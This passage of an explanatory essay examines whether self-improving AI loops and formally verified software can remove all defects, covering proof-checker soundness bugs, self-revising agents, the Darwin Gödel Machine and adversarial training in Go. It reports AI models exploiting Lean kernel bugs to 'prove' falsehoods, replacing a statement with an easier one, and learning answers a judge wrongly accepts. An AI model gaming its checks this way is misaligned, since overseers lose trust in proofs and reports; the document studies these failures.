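| Interface to unverified code | 11 | A server that applied an update twice if the network duplicated a message |
| The protocols themselves | 0 | |

The protocols are the rules the servers use to agree on the state of the data, and they are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for protocol bugs. In a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without such proofs, they counted 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The comparison is rough because those systems are much larger and have many more users.

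The bug in the build tool could have invalidated the whole proof. The tool read the verifier's first message but ignored a second one, which reported that the prover had crashed. After such a crash, the tool accepted any program, even one that asserted a contradiction. The version of the prover in IronFleet's package crashed every time it started.

Another bug arose because the proof of one function in Verdi does not account for memory, which is limited on a real machine. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the function ran out of memory and crashed the server that was helping the first one catch up.

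The bugs mostly involved only a few hundred lines of code at the edges of each system, and Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests for these parts that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. A proof can therefore make testing more efficient by showing which parts don't need it. But the evidence comes from only three small research systems, so we can't tell from it how common such bugs are elsewhere.

### An AI model searches a verified program

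In 2026, AI agents produced a large verified program. According to de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, a general-purpose AI rewrote the widely used data compression library zlib in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (software for writing and checking proofs). The AI also proved that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes what happened when a Claude agent attacked this program, called lean-zip. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, so that the agent wouldn't give up on learning that the code was verified. The agent then ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, or almost 106 million runs in total. It found no memory errors in lean-zip's verified code, but two bugs outside it:

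- **An unverified part of lean-zip:** the module that reads ZIP files trusts the file size stated in the file. A 156-byte file that claims to contain several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash.
- **Lean's runtime**, the code that every compiled Lean program relies on: to store *n* bytes, it reserves 24 + *n* bytes of memory. If *n* is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is too large for a 64-bit number and wraps around to 23. The program then tries to read far more data into those 23 bytes than they can hold.

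The second bug was in every version of Lean up to that time, so it could affect programs whose own proofs were flawless.

The contrast with Firefox and Linux is encouraging, since stronger detectors kept finding vulnerabilities in their code after others had searched it. But one weekend's work on a small program is a much weaker test than those projects went through, and the fuzzers mainly looked for crashes and memory errors rather than wrong results.

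The theorem about compressing and decompressing is also narrower than it may seem. It would hold even for a program that "compresses" data by leaving it unchanged. It covers only files that lean-zip itself has compressed, whereas an attacker would send it a file made in some other way. Lean-zip has further proofs about the compression method, but this theorem alone does not imply what they guarantee.

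### Bugs in the proof checker

In Lean, a component called the kernel does the final check of every proof. A soundness bug is a defect that lets a checker accept a proof of something false. One such bug can be enough to "prove" any statement, because everything follows from a contradiction.

Lean's release notes (2026) report that Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in the kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that a fix came out on 22 July. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Nobody has proved or refuted it in almost a century.

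The disproof passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, a checker that other people had written from scratch. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan traced it to another bug in the kernel. According to Lean's account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel failed to check certain parts of a definition. Nanoda did check them, but a week-old version had an unrelated bug, and in those parts the false proof used the kind of expression that this version wrongly accepted. Kumar could not rule out that the AI model had seen a public report of nanoda's bug.

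Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report, then reviewed the kernel more carefully. The notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list 12 kernel changes, five of which fix soundness problems, including the two from July. According to Openwall (2026), Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, commented that "this is going to keep happening" because AI models are very good at exploiting such bugs.

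Other checkers have had similar problems. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that people have found soundness bugs in many proof assistants, including Isabelle, which seL4's developers used for their proof.

These bugs don't cast much doubt on older proofs. Kumar's false proof worked only because it sent a definition directly to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that normally catches such errors. Someone writing an honest proof would be very unlikely to do this by accident. Once the developers have fixed the kernel, anyone can also use it to recheck old proofs, which takes little effort compared with writing them.

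A self-improving system might not write honest proofs, however. If its gate accepts any change that comes with a valid proof, a soundness bug is a shortcut to getting every change accepted. Training or search that favours accepted changes could find such a shortcut without anyone intending it, much as the model in Zhou's experiment learned to produce wrong answers that its judge accepted. (The Löbian obstacle is a separate problem, because it arises even if the checker has no bugs.)

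### Small kernels and second opinions

The usual reply is that a kernel can be small enough to inspect thoroughly, and that several independent kernels can check the same proof. The proof may be millions of lines long and come from an AI model that nobody trusts, but only the kernels and the statement of the theorem need scrutiny. A kernel is far less code to inspect than all the software that people might verify with it.

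The Collatz incident partly supports this reply. The false proof needed two different bugs in two programs, and the current version of nanoda would have rejected it. But the incident also shows that one can't simply multiply the checkers' error rates, because someone who knows both checkers' flaws can construct a proof that exploits both at once. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one in 1,000 false proofs and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million, but that figure applies only to false proofs that arise at random.

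Checkers may also share bugs. Lean's page on lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean itself, warns that it derives from the official kernel and so isn't really independent. Lean4lean had the same bug that the Collatz proof exploited. Lean now has a public collection of tests for checkers, and Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* lists results for at least a dozen checkers. That test concerns another flaw, in which the kernel could treat two different expressions as equal because the short codes it used to look them up were the same.

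The size of the kernel also matters. Three of the 12 changes in August concern nested inductive types, an advanced way of defining data structures. A kernel without this feature couldn't have had those bugs, although other software would then have to express the same definitions in simpler terms.

A find-and-fix loop is much more likely to end for a small, fixed kernel than for a web browser. The kernel applies a fixed set of logical rules, and engineers can prove that it applies them correctly. That proof also needs a checker, so some part of the trusted base always remains, but it can be one that many people have examined and that rarely changes.

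### What each change costs

A proof applies to one version of a program. If engineers change the code, they have to check that the proof still holds and repair it if it doesn't. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* notes that any long-lived proof will eventually need such repairs. The proofs for seL4 had grown from 200,000 lines to about 500,000 by 2015, as the developers added features and proved further properties.

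A system that keeps modifying itself would have to repeat the proof work in every round. The work on seL4 took about 3.3 person-years per 1,000 lines of verified code. Trustworthy Systems estimates that doing it again would take less than 10 person-years in total, or at most about 1.3 per 1,000 lines. At that rate, a system that rewrote 1,000 lines in each round would need more than a year of expert work before it could accept each new version.

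The work needed to verify a change depends on how much other code relies on the part that changes. Suppose a system has 100 components, each with its own specification and proof. A change that makes one component faster but keeps its specification needs only one new proof. If the change also alters the specification, and 60 other components rely on it, engineers may have to repair 61 proofs. Small improvements that keep specifications fixed therefore take much less work to verify than a redesign. Requiring proof for every change would favour these small improvements, and the self-improvement loop could stop at a version that only a redesign would improve.

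AI models are making these proofs much easier to produce. In *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)*, Stérin (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 the 260 lemmas (intermediate results) of an existing proof in another proof assistant, Rocq. The proof is about how long certain simple programs can run before they halt. The model proved 258 of the lemmas, and 70% of its proofs were shorter than the originals.

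This is impressive, but people had already divided the proof into true and useful lemmas. Galois's account suggests that this division may be the harder part. The most frustrating experiences with Lean it describes rarely came from proving a single theorem. In one example, a theorem turns out to be false because of an earlier choice about how to represent the data, and changing that choice means reworking the whole project. A self-improving system would often face this kind of problem, because its own changes could make old lemmas false.

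In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), AI agents studied three existing programs, wrote specifications and produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems, doing nearly all the work themselves. They also found real bugs in the software that flies a drone. The number of theorems shows that large-scale verification is possible with little human labour, but not how much of each program's behaviour the theorems cover. The theorems' value also depends on what they prove, since a proof that the drone can't crash would be worth more than many proofs about harmless details.

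Proof can also catch bugs that AI reviewers miss. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that verifying critical parts of the company's blockchain software turned up bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked. The company was reporting on its own project, but the result is plausible because a proof must cover every case, including rare ones a reviewer might skip.

### Who checks the specification

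As proofs become easier to produce, more depends on whether the specification is right. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that each entry in the output is at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI model could easily prove that it does. The specification must also require that the output contains the same entries as the input.

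AI models can make this problem worse. In *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, Jones (2026) warns that a model may replace the statement it should prove with an easier one, without showing that the two are equivalent. The checker then correctly accepts a proof of the wrong statement. So in an automated loop, somebody has to choose the statement in advance and confirm that the finished proof proves that statement.

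kelaenderkoe.pages.dev argues that people can't leave specifications to language models without a reliable, automated way to validate them. One method is to test the specification on a few representative inputs. For the list 3, 1, 2, a good specification of sorting should accept 1, 2, 3 and reject everything else. The weak specification above also accepts the empty list and 1, 1, 1, so the test exposes the gap. But this has the usual limits of testing.

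Fonseca and colleagues used a different method, deliberately breaking the program to check whether it would still pass verification. IronFleet's servers are supposed to carry out each request only once, even if the network delivers it twice. The researchers disabled this protection by changing seven lines of code, and the program still passed because the specification didn't require the protection.

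IronFleet's developers said they already knew about this and didn't consider it a bug, because they used a different definition of what the system should guarantee. They added a comment to the source code to clarify this. The disagreement was about what the servers should do, which no proof could have settled.

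## Do AI agents that rewrite themselves decide to stop?

Most AI agents that rewrite themselves have neither a proof nor a complete specification they can use to decide when they have finished. Stroganov's experiments left that decision to a language model, which could revise its own system prompt for up to 20 rounds or use a tool to declare that it had converged.

He tested six models under three instructions. "Freedom" set no goal at all. "Happiness" asked the model to create a happier version of itself, and "improvement" asked for a better one, but the model decided what "happier" and "better" meant. All three instructions presented stopping as acceptable. Every run began with an empty prompt, and each combination had three runs, 54 in all. The table shows how many ended with the model declaring convergence:

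| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 9 |
| All | 15 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 7 of 18 | 31 of 54 |

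Both Claude models stopped in every run, usually within three revisions. GPT-4o stopped in only 11% of its runs. Stopping was least common under the instruction to improve, at seven of 18 runs (39%). Six of those seven were Claude runs, and the other four models stopped in only one of their 12. Most of the rest reached the 20-round limit, but Grok-4's three runs ended after 18 or 19 revisions because they hit the limit on the length of the model's input.

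### Revisions without improvement

The models that kept revising their prompts did so in different ways. In the run that Stroganov extended to 101 revisions, GPT-4o's prompt mostly stayed between 200 and 300 words, but about 30% of its distinct words were new each time. In one revision, GPT-4o kept all eight sections, changed "Enhanced" to "Unbounded" and "Innovative" to "Pioneering", and called the result a "remarkable evolution". Grok-4 made tiny additions, such as "health literacy" in a list of values. Under the happiness instruction, GPT-5.1 kept adding permission to feel good to its prompts, one of which grew to 2,813 words.

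In one happiness run, Gemini 3 Pro called itself the Weaver, then became the Gardener because a tapestry "is dead; it does not grow". It later found fault with the Gardener too, but returned to that persona several times.

To check whether the revisions in the improvement runs helped, Stroganov had each model answer some of its own test questions under the old prompt and the new one. The same model then judged which answer was better, without knowing which prompt had produced each. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and a preference counted only if it was the same both times. Gemini 3 Pro was no longer available for this test.

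| Model | New version better | Old version better | No consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The judge found no gain at any of the 20 steps sampled for GPT-4o, from the first revision to the 96th. However, the judge's choice depended on the order of the answers in every case. A judge that always favoured the first answer would produce the same result however good the revisions were, so a better judge might have detected a difference.

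In blind comparisons, GPT-5.1 judged that its revisions had made its answers worse more than twice as often as better. It often preferred the older version's shorter, more focused answers.

Most of the Claude models' wins came from their first revision, which was compared with having no system prompt. Of the six comparisons involving later revisions, two favoured the new version, two favoured the old one and two were inconclusive. This fits the models having stopped when revision was no longer helping, but six comparisons are far too few to establish that.

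### What makes a model stop?

The models that always stopped also rejected the largest shares of their own drafts. Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 71.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 68.2%, compared with 3.6% for GPT-4o. Part of this link may result from how rejection is measured, since any draft that a model abandons just before stopping counts as rejected. A higher rejection rate also didn't always go with more frequent stopping. Gemini 3 Pro rejected 43.8% of its drafts and stopped in two of nine runs, while Grok-4 rejected 18.1% and stopped in six.

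The Claude models also tested more, running 14 to 18 conversations per revision, while GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 ran fewer than three. But testing didn't guarantee that a model would stop. In its improvement runs, Grok-4 reused old test questions 37 times, more than any other model, and never declared convergence.

None of the models seems to have considered that a difference between two versions could be due to chance. Stroganov found no mention of this possibility in 631 notes in which the models evaluated drafts or explained their decisions in the improvement runs, and no model repeated a test to rule it out.

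In one freedom run, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped because it had found no clear failures in 19 varied scenarios. But a prompt that caused a problem in 5% of conversations would have a 38% chance of passing 19 random tests.

The experiment has important limits. The models could change only their prompts, not their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or their tools. Stroganov ran each combination only three times, so one different outcome would change a rate by 33 percentage points. He didn't test the prompts on an outside benchmark, so every judgement of success came from the model being tested. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. He also discloses that Claude, which did well in the study, helped write the paper. Still, the results suggest that a loop's stopping point can depend more on the model's tendencies than on whether anything is left to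 improve.

### Correcting some answers and spoiling others

An imperfect judge can prevent a clean end even if it is right most of the time. Suppose a model reviews its own answers in rounds. Each round corrects a wrong answer with probability *c* and spoils a right one with probability *s*. If a share *a* of the answers is right, the share after the next round is

*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that accuracy then settles at

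*c*/(*c* + *s*)

If each round corrects a wrong answer with probability *c* = 0.4 and spoils a right one with probability *s* = 0.1, the share of right answers approaches 0.8. With 1,000 answers, 800 are then right and 200 wrong. The next round spoils 80 right answers and corrects 80 wrong ones on average, so the total stays at about 800 while about 160 answers change. A loop that stops only after a round with no changes will practically never stop.

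With these probabilities, each round halves the distance to 80%, so the model approaches 80% wherever it starts. A model that starts at 50% goes to 65%, 72.5%, about 76% and so on. One that starts at 95% falls to 87.5% after a single round, so it would have done better to keep its first answers.

Better detection raises the limit, but how much depends on which errors the detector avoids. Doubling the chance of correcting a wrong answer, from 0.4 to 0.8, raises the limit from 80% to 89%. Cutting the chance of spoiling a right answer from 0.1 to 0.01 instead raises it to almost 98%. If the model never spoils a right answer and always has some chance of correcting a wrong one, accuracy approaches 100%.

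Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight language models and eight sets of questions, repeating the questions for five rounds. They estimated *c* and *s* from a single round, and the resulting curves closely matched the measured accuracy. They also started one model, Llama 3 8B, at accuracies from 0% to 100%, and it always ended at about the same level. With a simulated perfect checker, accuracy approached 100%, but this mostly confirms the arithmetic, because the researchers stopped right answers from changing.

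The experiments used older models and only five rounds, and the formula can give the wrong limit when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. Each round corrects 80% of the wrong answers to easy questions and spoils none of the right ones. It corrects no answers to hard questions and spoils 20% of the right ones. If 80% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones are answered correctly at the start, the average rates from the first round give a limit of 80%. The true limit is 50%, because every easy question ends up with a right answer and every hard one with a wrong answer. The average rates for Llama 3 8B hardly changed from round to round, so this was probably not a serious problem for that model.

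### A reviewer that always finds something

False alarms cause a similar problem even when nothing is wrong. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 sound items, such as functions in a program, and has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting each one. It raises ten false alarms per pass on average, and its chance of raising none is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000. An agent that waited for a pass with no alarms would need about 23,000 passes on average.

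| False-alarm rate per item | Average false alarms in 1,000 items | Chance of a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |

A larger system needs an even lower false-alarm rate. With 10,000 items, a rate of 0.1% again gives an average of ten false alarms per pass and almost no chance of a clean report.

Acting on false alarms can also create real defects. If the reviewer raises ten false alarms per pass, and one in ten unnecessary repairs breaks a sound item, each pass adds about one defect. If the reviewer also finds half of the real defects in each pass, and the agent repairs them correctly, the number of defects settles at about two. From then on, the reviewer reports about 11 items per pass, only one of which has a defect, so the agent never finishes.

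If the agent knows the false-alarm rate, it could stop when reports fall to about ten per pass. But that number typically varies by chance, up or down by about three, which is enough to hide one or two real defects.

Another option is to act only when a second reviewer agrees. If both have a false-alarm rate of 1% and their errors are independent, this lowers the rate to 0.01%. But similar reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026), 30 agents, all built on Claude models, tried to fix the same 55 software issues and failed about 36% of the time on average. If their failures had been independent and equally likely on every issue, at least half of the agents would have failed on about 7% of the issues. Instead, at least half failed on 42%. These were failures to fix bugs rather than false alarms, but similar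 models may well share their false alarms too.

Checks that don't rely on a model's opinion, such as Mozilla's tests to reproduce suspected bugs in Firefox, are more useful.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Several self-improving systems score each version on a benchmark instead of relying on the model's assessment of itself. STOP, an early example by Zelikman and colleagues, improves the program that improves other programs. It changes the scaffold, the surrounding software that gives the language model its tools, prompts and working methods, but not the model itself.

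The Darwin Gödel Machine applies this idea to a coding agent. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe how each round works:

- The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
- The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a new feature.
- It adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
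- The new agent attempts a set of coding tasks, and enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A new agent doesn't have to beat its parent to enter the archive, and every agent in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent. In one run, the agents created at rounds 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents, but both were ancestors of the run's best agent. A rule that accepted only agents with higher scores than their parents would have rejected them.

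An archive also protects against the losses that occur in self-correction. A bad revision doesn't erase the good version it came from, so the best version in the archive can't get worse. But the system still has to identify that version from noisy scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine compared agents on 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages. The best score on those tasks rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, but on the full benchmark the same agent improved only from 14.2% to 30.7%. With 50 tasks, chance typically moves such a score by about 6.5 percentage points, and picking the highest of many scores favours lucky ones.

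Two successors changed how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agent to modify based on how well all of an agent's descendants have done. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept that method but gave the agents more evidence to learn from. An agent can compare its own attempts at different tasks. If it failed a task, it can also study how an agent from another branch handled that task.

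| System | Language model | Benchmark | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin | o3-mini | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench | 68.3% | 73.3% |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | SWE-bench | 68.3% | 78.3% |
| Huxley | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.2% |

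The Darwin results aren't comparable with the others because they come from different models and sets of tasks. On SWE-bench, the gap between Huxley and Mendel is only three tasks out of 60, which could easily be due to chance. The gap on Polyglot is much larger, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford only a few independent runs.

### Who set the limit?

None of these agents decided that it had finished. Every run stopped at a limit the researchers had set. Zhang and colleagues ended their runs after 80 rounds, and a single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. They call it an open question whether a longer run would keep improving. Liu and colleagues gave both of their systems 200 evaluations and 24 rounds of self-modification.

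Some simplified versions leveled off sooner. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, instead of letting improved agents modify themselves, scores rose at first but the gains soon tapered off. When they removed the archive and always modified the latest agent, one bad change made later improvements harder.

The Polyglot results show that a low final score does not always mean the language model has reached its limit. Huxley and Mendel used the same model, first agent and budget, but Huxley ended at 77.9% and Mendel at 93.2%. Without its comparisons across branches, Mendel reached only 74.6%.

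An agent's score can also stop rising because the benchmark has a maximum. With a stronger language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Mendel's best Polyglot agent solved 96.9% of the full benchmark. That leaves seven of 225 tasks unsolved, so the curve has to flatten soon, even if the agent could still improve at programming in general.

Gains on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Huxley's Polyglot agent scored 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, below the unmodified agent's 16.7%. Mendel's Polyglot agent scored 26.7%.

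Someone has to choose the target, and most developers choose one that a machine can check. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 45 recent systems and found that 69% improve against a target such as a test suite or an answer key. In a separate count of 55 self-improvement loops across 22 fields, only one relied on expert judgement without a definite right answer. Much of law, history and philosophy has no test suite to replace an imperfect judge, so false alarms and spoiled answers become problems again.

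### Do gains continue only if new changes become possible?

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a general rule that gains from self-improvement die out if the set of changes an agent can reach stays fixed, and can continue only if that set grows. In their view, a better scaffold lets the same language model do more but doesn't make the model itself more capable.

A frozen model might still find new changes to make by rewriting its scaffold. For example, an agent could write a script that runs tests separately, then use it in later rounds to check patches it couldn't check before. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which improves its own tools in this way while working on a task.

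Suppose quality can't exceed 1, starts at 0.2 and never falls. The gains can then add up to at most 0.8, so no more than 80 rounds can each add 0.01 or more, and the gains must shrink towards zero. If instead every round adds at least some fixed positive amount, quality eventually passes any limit.

But this argument depends on the limit on quality, not on a fixed set of changes. A benchmark score can't exceed 100% even if new changes keep becoming possible. Without a limit on quality, a fixed set of changes can allow endless gains. For example, if a program's quality is the largest number it prints, there is always a better program in the same language. The paper acknowledges that its assumption that quality has a maximum is the hardest to defend. It also notes that a growing set of changes isn't enough by itself, since the gains could still shrink.

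The gains also don't have to shrink steadily. A loop could gain 0.001 in each of 50 rounds and then 0.3 in the next, so a flat stretch is weak evidence that improvement is over.

The rule also assumes that no scaffold can raise a frozen model's quality above some limit. This may be true in practice, but for problems whose answers are easy to check, the limit depends heavily on time. Even a fairly weak model might write a program that runs Levin's search, so running time, rather than skill, would limit it.

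### Testing the rule

The evidence so far doesn't settle whether a fixed set of changes makes gains die out. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave their agents four rounds to fix each of the 55 issues, and the gain per round shrank towards zero, but the issues that remained after each round were also fewer and harder. In 401 real sessions of AI-assisted programming, the amount of code changed also fell from one commit (a saved set of changes) to the next. But the same pattern appeared in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools, so it may be typical of programming projects.

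The Darwin Gödel Machine's results suggest that the model and the scaffold limit each other. With the original scaffold, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% on SWE-bench, slightly below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 20.0%. With the improved scaffold, the newer model scored 59.5% and the older one 50.0%.

These scores still don't show whether the improved agent can solve tasks that the original couldn't solve in any number of attempts. Suppose the original agent has a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt. It will probably fail on a single attempt, but it has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. A new scaffold that raises the chance per attempt to 50% would greatly improve the benchmark score without making any new task solvable. Some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains may be of this kind, since one of its improvements was to make several attempts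 at a task and have a model choose the best.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose an experiment that would separate the two effects, but they haven't run it. Researchers would keep the language model fixed and add one capability at a time to the scaffold. After each addition, they would measure the gain per round and count how many tasks the agent could solve at least once in many attempts. If that count stayed the same while the score rose, the agent would only be getting more reliable at tasks it could already solve, and its gains would have to end once it solved all of them every time.

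## Can the defects of a trained model be repaired until none is left?

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors rewrite the software around a language model but not the model itself. To repair a defect in the model, developers have to change its weights by training it further. They give it examples of the behaviour they want, and training adjusts the weights to bring the model's outputs closer to those examples.

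Developers can specify what a sorting program should do for every input, but nobody can do this for an assistant that should be honest and helpful in any conversation, so developers rely on benchmarks and examples. They also can't trace a fault to a line of code, because each weight affects many outputs.

Repairing one output of a trained model can change other outputs. Suppose a model has two weights and computes 2*a* + *b* from the inputs *a* and *b*. For *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 it returns 3, but the right answer is 2. Training on this example lowers both weights equally and gives 1.5*a* + 0.5*b*, which returns 2. But for *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the model used to return 2 and now returns 1.5. If 2 was right, the repair has introduced a defect. Repairs to ordinary code can also introduce defects, but a programmer could have added an exception for the one bad input and left every other output unchanged.

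### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

The board game Go is a good test of whether repeated repair can remove a model's serious defects. The rules settle who has won, and the best programs play far better than people. Even so, in 2023 Tony Wang and others reported training an attacker that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The attacker lost to amateurs, but it could lead KataGo to misjudge groups of stones that form a ring.

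*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first was to include positions from known attacks in KataGo's training, which its developers had already begun doing. For the second, the researchers trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. The researchers then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo. The third defence was a Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design.

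New attackers beat all three. Their win rates depended on how many steps the program searched before each move:

| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| Trained on known attacks, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on known attacks, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
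| After nine rounds, against a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two defences did stop the attacks they were aimed at. The KataGo versions trained on known attacks never lost to the original attacker. In the nine-round experiment, KataGo quickly learned to beat each attacker in more than 95% of games, and the final version could still beat all the earlier attackers. Old weaknesses probably stayed repaired because the training data included games from every previous round. The defence also made new attacks harder, since the separate attacker rarely won once KataGo searched more deeply. But that attacker needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat.

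Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring. People can barely tell these variations apart and can defend against them all in much the same way, but KataGo had to learn each one almost separately. A person might count one defect where the training loop has to make many repairs. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so repairing defects one at a time is impractical, even if no repair undoes another.

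Tseng and colleagues still think that training a Go program on a large enough collection of attacks may fully defend it. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. A better detector might therefore bring the loop closer to its end by finding enough variations for the network to learn a general defense. The programs date from 2022 to 2024, and nine rounds may have been too few.

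### Later attackers and defenders

Newer results for language models are more encouraging. In *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacker and a defender trained against each other, and in separate tests the defender's resistance to attacks rose almost steadily. The attacker kept switching to new approaches as the defender learned to stop the old ones. However, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks, which can make a defender look more robust than it is. Training each attacker against several defenders made its attacks more varied.

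Resistance to a new attacker trained against the repaired model is stronger evidence of repair than resistance to a fixed set of tests. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports such a test on a small network that helps to correct errors in quantum computers. Training against attacks cut the original attacker's success rate from 91.2% to 16.2%. A new attacker then had 96% fewer successes at the network's main weak spot, but most of its successes came from another weak spot it found. The network's accuracy on ordinary inputs also fell from about 96% to 94.5%. The paper reports only one round of repair, so it doesn't show whether further rounds would eventually leave no weak spots.

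*AutoDojo* (2026) argues that defences that look for malicious text are at a disadvantage because the attacker always moves last. It reports that the most robust defences instead restricted which sources an AI agent could draw on when using tools.

### Models that train on their own outputs

In some training loops, the model learns from its own outputs, with no attacker involved. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) proves that one such loop, SPIN, has a fixed point. In each round, the model answers questions that humans have also answered, and the next version learns to prefer the human answers to its predecessor's.

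According to the theorem, with suitable settings, the process stops only when the model gives each answer exactly as often as people do. The two sets of answers are then indistinguishable, so there is nothing left to learn. The theorem assumes that the model can match the human answers and that each round of training finds the best possible weights.

Suppose people answer a question with A 80% of the time and B 20%, so the odds of A are 4 to 1. The model starts at even odds. With one choice of settings, each round multiplies the model's odds by the human odds and takes the square root, which gives 2 to 1 after the first round and about 2.8 to 1 after the second. Over four rounds, the model's share of A answers rises from 50% to 67%, 74%, 77% and 79%, and it keeps approaching 80% without reaching it.

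The gains shrank in the experiment too. A language model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds. The first round added 2.66 points, the second 1.32, and the last two about 1.04 together.

The fixed point is only as good as the answers the model imitates. If B is wrong, the final model will still give a wrong answer 20% of the time. The paper acknowledges that fixed human data puts a ceiling on performance. (In the experiment, the answers actually came from an OpenAI model.)

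Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied models that repeatedly train on a mixture of real data and their own output. Let λ be the number of generated examples for each real one. They prove that the model converges to the best one of its kind if it starts close enough to it and

λ(1 + *L*ε/α) < 1/2

Here ε is the distance between the best model's output and the real data, and *L* and α describe the training objective near that model. If the best model is perfect, ε is 0 and the condition becomes λ < 1/2. With one generated image for every four real ones, λ is 1/4, and each later round eventually cuts the distance to the best model to about a third of its previous value or less.

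This theorem assumes unlimited data. A second theorem shows that, with limited data, the model is likely to stay near the best one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In one experiment, an image generator remained stable even with equal numbers of real and generated images. On photographs of faces, the same type of generator was stable only when λ was below 0.5.

All the image generators got worse when they trained only on their own output. An example shows why. Suppose a model fits a bell curve to ten numbers, draws ten new numbers from that curve, fits a new curve to those, and so on. The width of the curve shrinks by about 2.7% per round on average, so only about 6% of it is left after 100 rounds. Eventually the model produces practically the same number every time, which is a stable stopping point but a useless one.

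### When checking is no better than answering

To improve beyond the data it started with, a model needs a way to tell its good answers from its bad ones. If it is better at checking answers than at producing them, it can generate several, pick the best and train on that. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) treats the gap between these two abilities as the source of improvement, and finds that performance levels off after repeated training.

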